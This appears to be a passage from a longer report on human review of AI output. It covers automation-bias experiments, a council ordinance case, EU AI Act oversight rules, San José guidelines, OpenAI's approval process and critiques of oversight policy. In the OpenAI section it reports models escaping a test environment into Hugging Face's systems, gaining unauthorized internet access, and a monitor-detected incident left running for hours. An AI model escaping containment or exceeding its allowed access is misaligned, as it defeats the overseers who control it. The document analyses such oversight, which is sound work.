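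It is harder to say whether they were right to change. The board's reasons are some evidence that they were, since its members were experts who had already studied the patients. But a persuasive wrong recommendation would also come with reasons. In a better test, other specialists would judge the original and revised decisions without knowing which was which, and researchers would also count the faulty recommendations that the board rejected.

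### From a forecast to an ordinance

A forecast of reoffending has one answer, and a person who reads the eight facts about a defendant can make their own guess in under a minute. But a council member who reads a $25 annual fee in a 40-page draft ordinance usually has no other figure in mind to compare it with.

The experiments also leave out the main reason that proposals go unread, which is that members rely on others to read them. Few participants had much to gain by doing this, because they had only a few facts to look at, they earned money for correct answers, and Chiang and colleagues removed group members who did nothing for two minutes. Groups on a council may therefore check less than these experiments suggest, because some members will vote without opening the file.

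Wrong advice was also common in most of the experiments. COMPAS was wrong in more than 40% of cases, and the mock-up for the logic puzzles was wrong in almost a third. Participants therefore had more reason to stay alert than council members do when faults are rare.

A long text also gives a group more chances to miss something. If members caught each fault as rarely as the groups with COMPAS rejected a wrong forecast, about 32% of the time, they would miss an average of 3.4 faults in a proposal with five, and they would catch all five less than once in 200 proposals. A real council could do much better or much worse, but rejecting one wrong forecast is clearly easier than clearing a whole document of errors.

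In other ways a written proposal is easier to check than a forecast. Members can use a list of districts to check whether Kingsland has a heavy industrial district, but they have no such source for whether a defendant will reoffend. Once a member has found the list, the discussion should be short. The experiments with forecasts therefore probably underestimate how well a group can deal with errors of this kind, provided that someone checks.

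*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is closer to this work. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked each case against separate legal requirements, with or without an AI recommendation on each requirement. People with AI help generally did better than people without it or the AI alone. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most, and the correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt.

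That is encouraging for AI-assisted document review, but these reviewers had to check every requirement, whereas a council member only has to vote. The AI also gave them recommendations about a case and hadn't written the document under review.

Dividing a problem into parts doesn't always help people who work with AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Seeing the AI's two leading answers helped people when its answer was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers. They avoided this overreliance but did only about as well as people with no help. A council that splits an ordinance into parts would likewise need members who can judge the parts.

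Council members can't write their own ordinance before each meeting, but they could also adapt the idea of deciding first by noting a few choices before they open the draft, such as how large a fine should be or who may grant exceptions. A council member in Kingsland who had written "only the council grants exceptions" would probably have stopped at the clause that let the city manager waive the cooling requirement.

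Such notes are less help with something that nobody thinks of, like the public hearing that Kingsland never held. That omission resembles the events that Skitka's automated aid failed to announce, which neither a second crew member nor special training helped students notice. The default-judgment reviewers had an advantage because they could use a list of requirements to check for things the document didn't mention. If "public hearing held" had been on such a list in March 2026, a council member could have found the most serious fault in the data center ordinance without reading the ordinance.

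## Rules that require people to review AI output

A law could make such a checklist compulsory, but most existing rules on AI output only require someone to oversee a system or check what it produces. They rarely define what the check must include, so a body can often comply with a nominal review.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a visa. In the current text published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

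Article 14 also names automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, especially when the system makes recommendations to people who then decide.

Being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. In Skitka's flight experiment, instructing students to verify the computer's recommendations made no difference, but training them on its typical errors helped them reject wrong ones. The evidence is therefore better for the requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that overseers understand a system's limitations than for its requirement that they remain aware of automation bias.

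*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better systems are harder to supervise, because people who trust a system notice fewer of its failures. The post also complains that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems. The current text does acknowledge them, but it offers no tested remedy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that an official be able to overrule an AI system, but doesn't require her to examine any particular output. A system could therefore fully comply even if the official using it approves every recommendation within two seconds. A regulator could still argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system if its overseers never catch a mistake, and could test whether they do by deliberately planting errors in its output.

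Drafting legislation isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't cover a European council that passed an ordinance like Kingsland's.

The rule doesn't apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the act took effect six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

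### Two people for one match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

Suppose a system reports 100 matches, of which 10 are false, and each checker misses 30% of the false ones. On average, one checker lets three false matches through. If two people check independently and both must agree, an average of 0.9 get through. If the second person just confirms whatever the first one decided, the average is still three. Requiring two independent checkers to agree also rejects more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of the 90 true matches, one checker rejects nine and two reject about 17.

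The benefit depends on the two checks being separate. Even people who never speak to each other may be fooled by the same resemblance, since they are looking at the same two photographs. Recital 73, part of the act's introductory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows both checkers to come from the same organization and one of them to be the person operating the system. Under the recital, it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications, although a record of two people clicking "confirm" doesn't show that either of them compared the faces.

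The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border guards are presumably among the main users of these systems, so the rule's reach will depend heavily on how often lawmakers use this exception.

### A footnote on the staff report

The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) include drafting a council memo from an outline as a good use of a chatbot. If a "substantial portion" of the final text comes from AI, city staff must name the system in a note and confirm that someone checked the facts. The sample note includes the sentence "The content was edited and fact-checked by City staff." Factual statements must also cite a credible source other than the AI, such as an official city document.

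The requirement to cite sources is more useful than the confirmation, because a council member can look up a source. A citation to the zoning code would have led a reader in Kingsland to the list of districts. The confirmation doesn't identify which facts staff checked, and an employee can copy it from the last memo. It could even make review worse. In the volunteer's dilemma, members read less when they expect fewer faults, so the confirmation may discourage them from reading even if nobody checked the facts.

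The 2023 guidelines left "substantial portion" for a working group to define later. An employee who rewrites half of a chatbot's sentences could reasonably decide that no note is needed, even though the chatbot supplied the fee and the deadline in the text. San José also had a tougher rule for uses that could affect people's rights, freedoms or access to services. More than one person had to review those documents thoroughly before the city finalized or acted on them.

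Nobody seems to have published evidence that such notes change what councils notice. San José requires staff to fill in a one-minute form when they use generative AI for work. The city uses the forms only to track overall use, but they could also help show whether staff are leaving notes out. If staff reported 500 uses for council memos in a year and only ten memos carried a note, the city would have reason to check. To learn whether the notes improve review, it would also have to compare the questions members ask, or the errors they catch, in memos with and without a note.

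### How OpenAI approves its models

AI companies have internal committees that review much more dangerous proposals than a parking ordinance, such as whether to release a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI described its process in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers in detail. A model passes through three stages:

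1. **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment cut off from the internet.
2. **Staff use:** Employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
3. **Release:** Customers get access.

A safety review evaluates the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, may examine the decisions. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, supervises these decisions.

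Unlike a city council, which votes on what its staff recommend, OpenAI's expert advisory group makes recommendations to the executives who want to launch the product, and the executives decide. If they nearly always follow the group's advice, it has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because OpenAI doesn't routinely publish the recommendations or how often leadership rejects them.

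OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being valid. This is useful because it gives later readers something definite to check. For example, if the justification assumes that the model can't reach the internet, anyone who learns that it did knows that the approval should be reviewed again. But the framework leaves the conclusion to "holistic judgment," and OpenAI consults outside experts only "as available and appropriate."

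OpenAI wants to go further and write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." A safety case would give reviewers more to examine than a list of test scores. But the proposer writes it, so it will be only as good as the attempts to find flaws in it, and the example of Coast's board, which had a complete protocol, shows that a complete document doesn't ensure anyone will look for them.

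### What the reviews missed and what they stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the board committee supposedly has the power to halt releases. That power would have helped little here, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A committee that examines models just before launch can miss the period when they are least tested. In principle, OpenAI's requirement for safety documents during training addresses this gap.

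OpenAI has since held back several projects:

- In August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.
- From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got limited internet access.
- On September 28, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that its researchers had raised the concerns. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior, and its head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar."

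The Astra delay is the best evidence of real review, because the company had a nearly finished product and changed its plans after its own researchers objected. Those researchers may have done the review before any committee met. The September pause is weaker evidence about committees, since it followed an incident that monitoring software detected. The software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours.

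Companies have a reason to announce when they were careful, so these delays may not be typical. A more useful record would list every proposal to move a model to the next stage, with the conditions reviewers attached and any recommendation leadership rejected.

OpenAI's framework has no rule about whether AI may write the justification that reviewers read. AI does produce some of the evidence behind such decisions, because teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment, and a failed attempt counts in favor of the safeguards. This is sensible, since the models are good at finding weaknesses. But if a model misses a hole and then helps write the report on the test, the committee may read a confident report that omits the hole. Reviewers could ask for the raw results and have a different team repeat part of the test with different tools.

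### Outside assessors

Outsiders can check whether an internal review took place. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that would examine its safety work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access."

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet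 for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Von Arx's objection is serious. The surveillance court's judges missed Carter Page's work with another agency because the person they depended on gave a wrong answer, and an assessor who can speak only to approved staff could be misled in the same way. Still, assessors with limited access to internal tools may find problems that a committee reading summaries would miss. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns.

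Employees may also hesitate to speak. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the advisory group and the board committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. Wang had helped lead the safety case program. This is one side of a dispute, but the committees need to hear such concerns, because a safety case is much less reliable if people who know its weak points keep quiet.

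### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can make matters worse. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

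Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

People do sometimes catch errors. The reviewers of default judgments caught most of the wrong AI recommendations, though they had to check each legal requirement separately. Green's proposal is consistent with this result, because it would let an agency use a form of oversight that has passed such a test. The evidence against relying on a person's mere presence is therefore much stronger than the evidence against well-designed checks.

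A harder problem is that Green's remedy ends with another approval. A council could pass a 60-page justification for a new system as easily as Kingsland's council passed its Title VI policy, and a chatbot could write the justification. His approach still has a practical advantage, because if a city uses AI for 200 drafts a year, its council is more likely to carefully examine one decision about how staff use and check the system than 200 drafts.

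Green was writing about algorithms that governments use in decisions. A council can't drop its vote on an AI-written ordinance, even if the evidence shows that members rarely catch faults, because only the vote can make the text law. But it can stop treating the vote as proof that someone checked the text.

### Designing for reviewers who fail

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and asks how to design institutions that allow for this. He borrows from democracies, which limit officials' power rather than assume they are competent or honest. He proposes six principles, under which overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently.

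Laux also distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In the first, no decision is made until a person acts, as with a council's vote or the two-person check on a face match. In the second, the system proceeds unless a person intervenes, as when OpenAI's staff stop a training job. The first can fail because people approve out of habit, and the second because nobody is watching. A council should therefore ask its approvers for reasons, and a company should measure how quickly its monitors notice and respond to problems.

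The evidence for the six principles is mixed. Chinese directors objected more in their final term, which supports limited periods. Transparency made newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee prepare more but object less. Deciding collectively looks like the weakest of the six on its own, since groups given COMPAS forecasts followed wrong ones more often than individuals did. It would probably work better if each member had to write down a reason before hearing from the others.

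Distrust also takes time and erodes goodwill. A city manager who must justify every detail may stop proposing improvements, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. A council can limit these effects by demanding reasons only for choices that matter, such as fees, exceptions and deadlines. An official who has read the draft can give those reasons in a few minutes, and one who hasn't will have to find out where the numbers came from.
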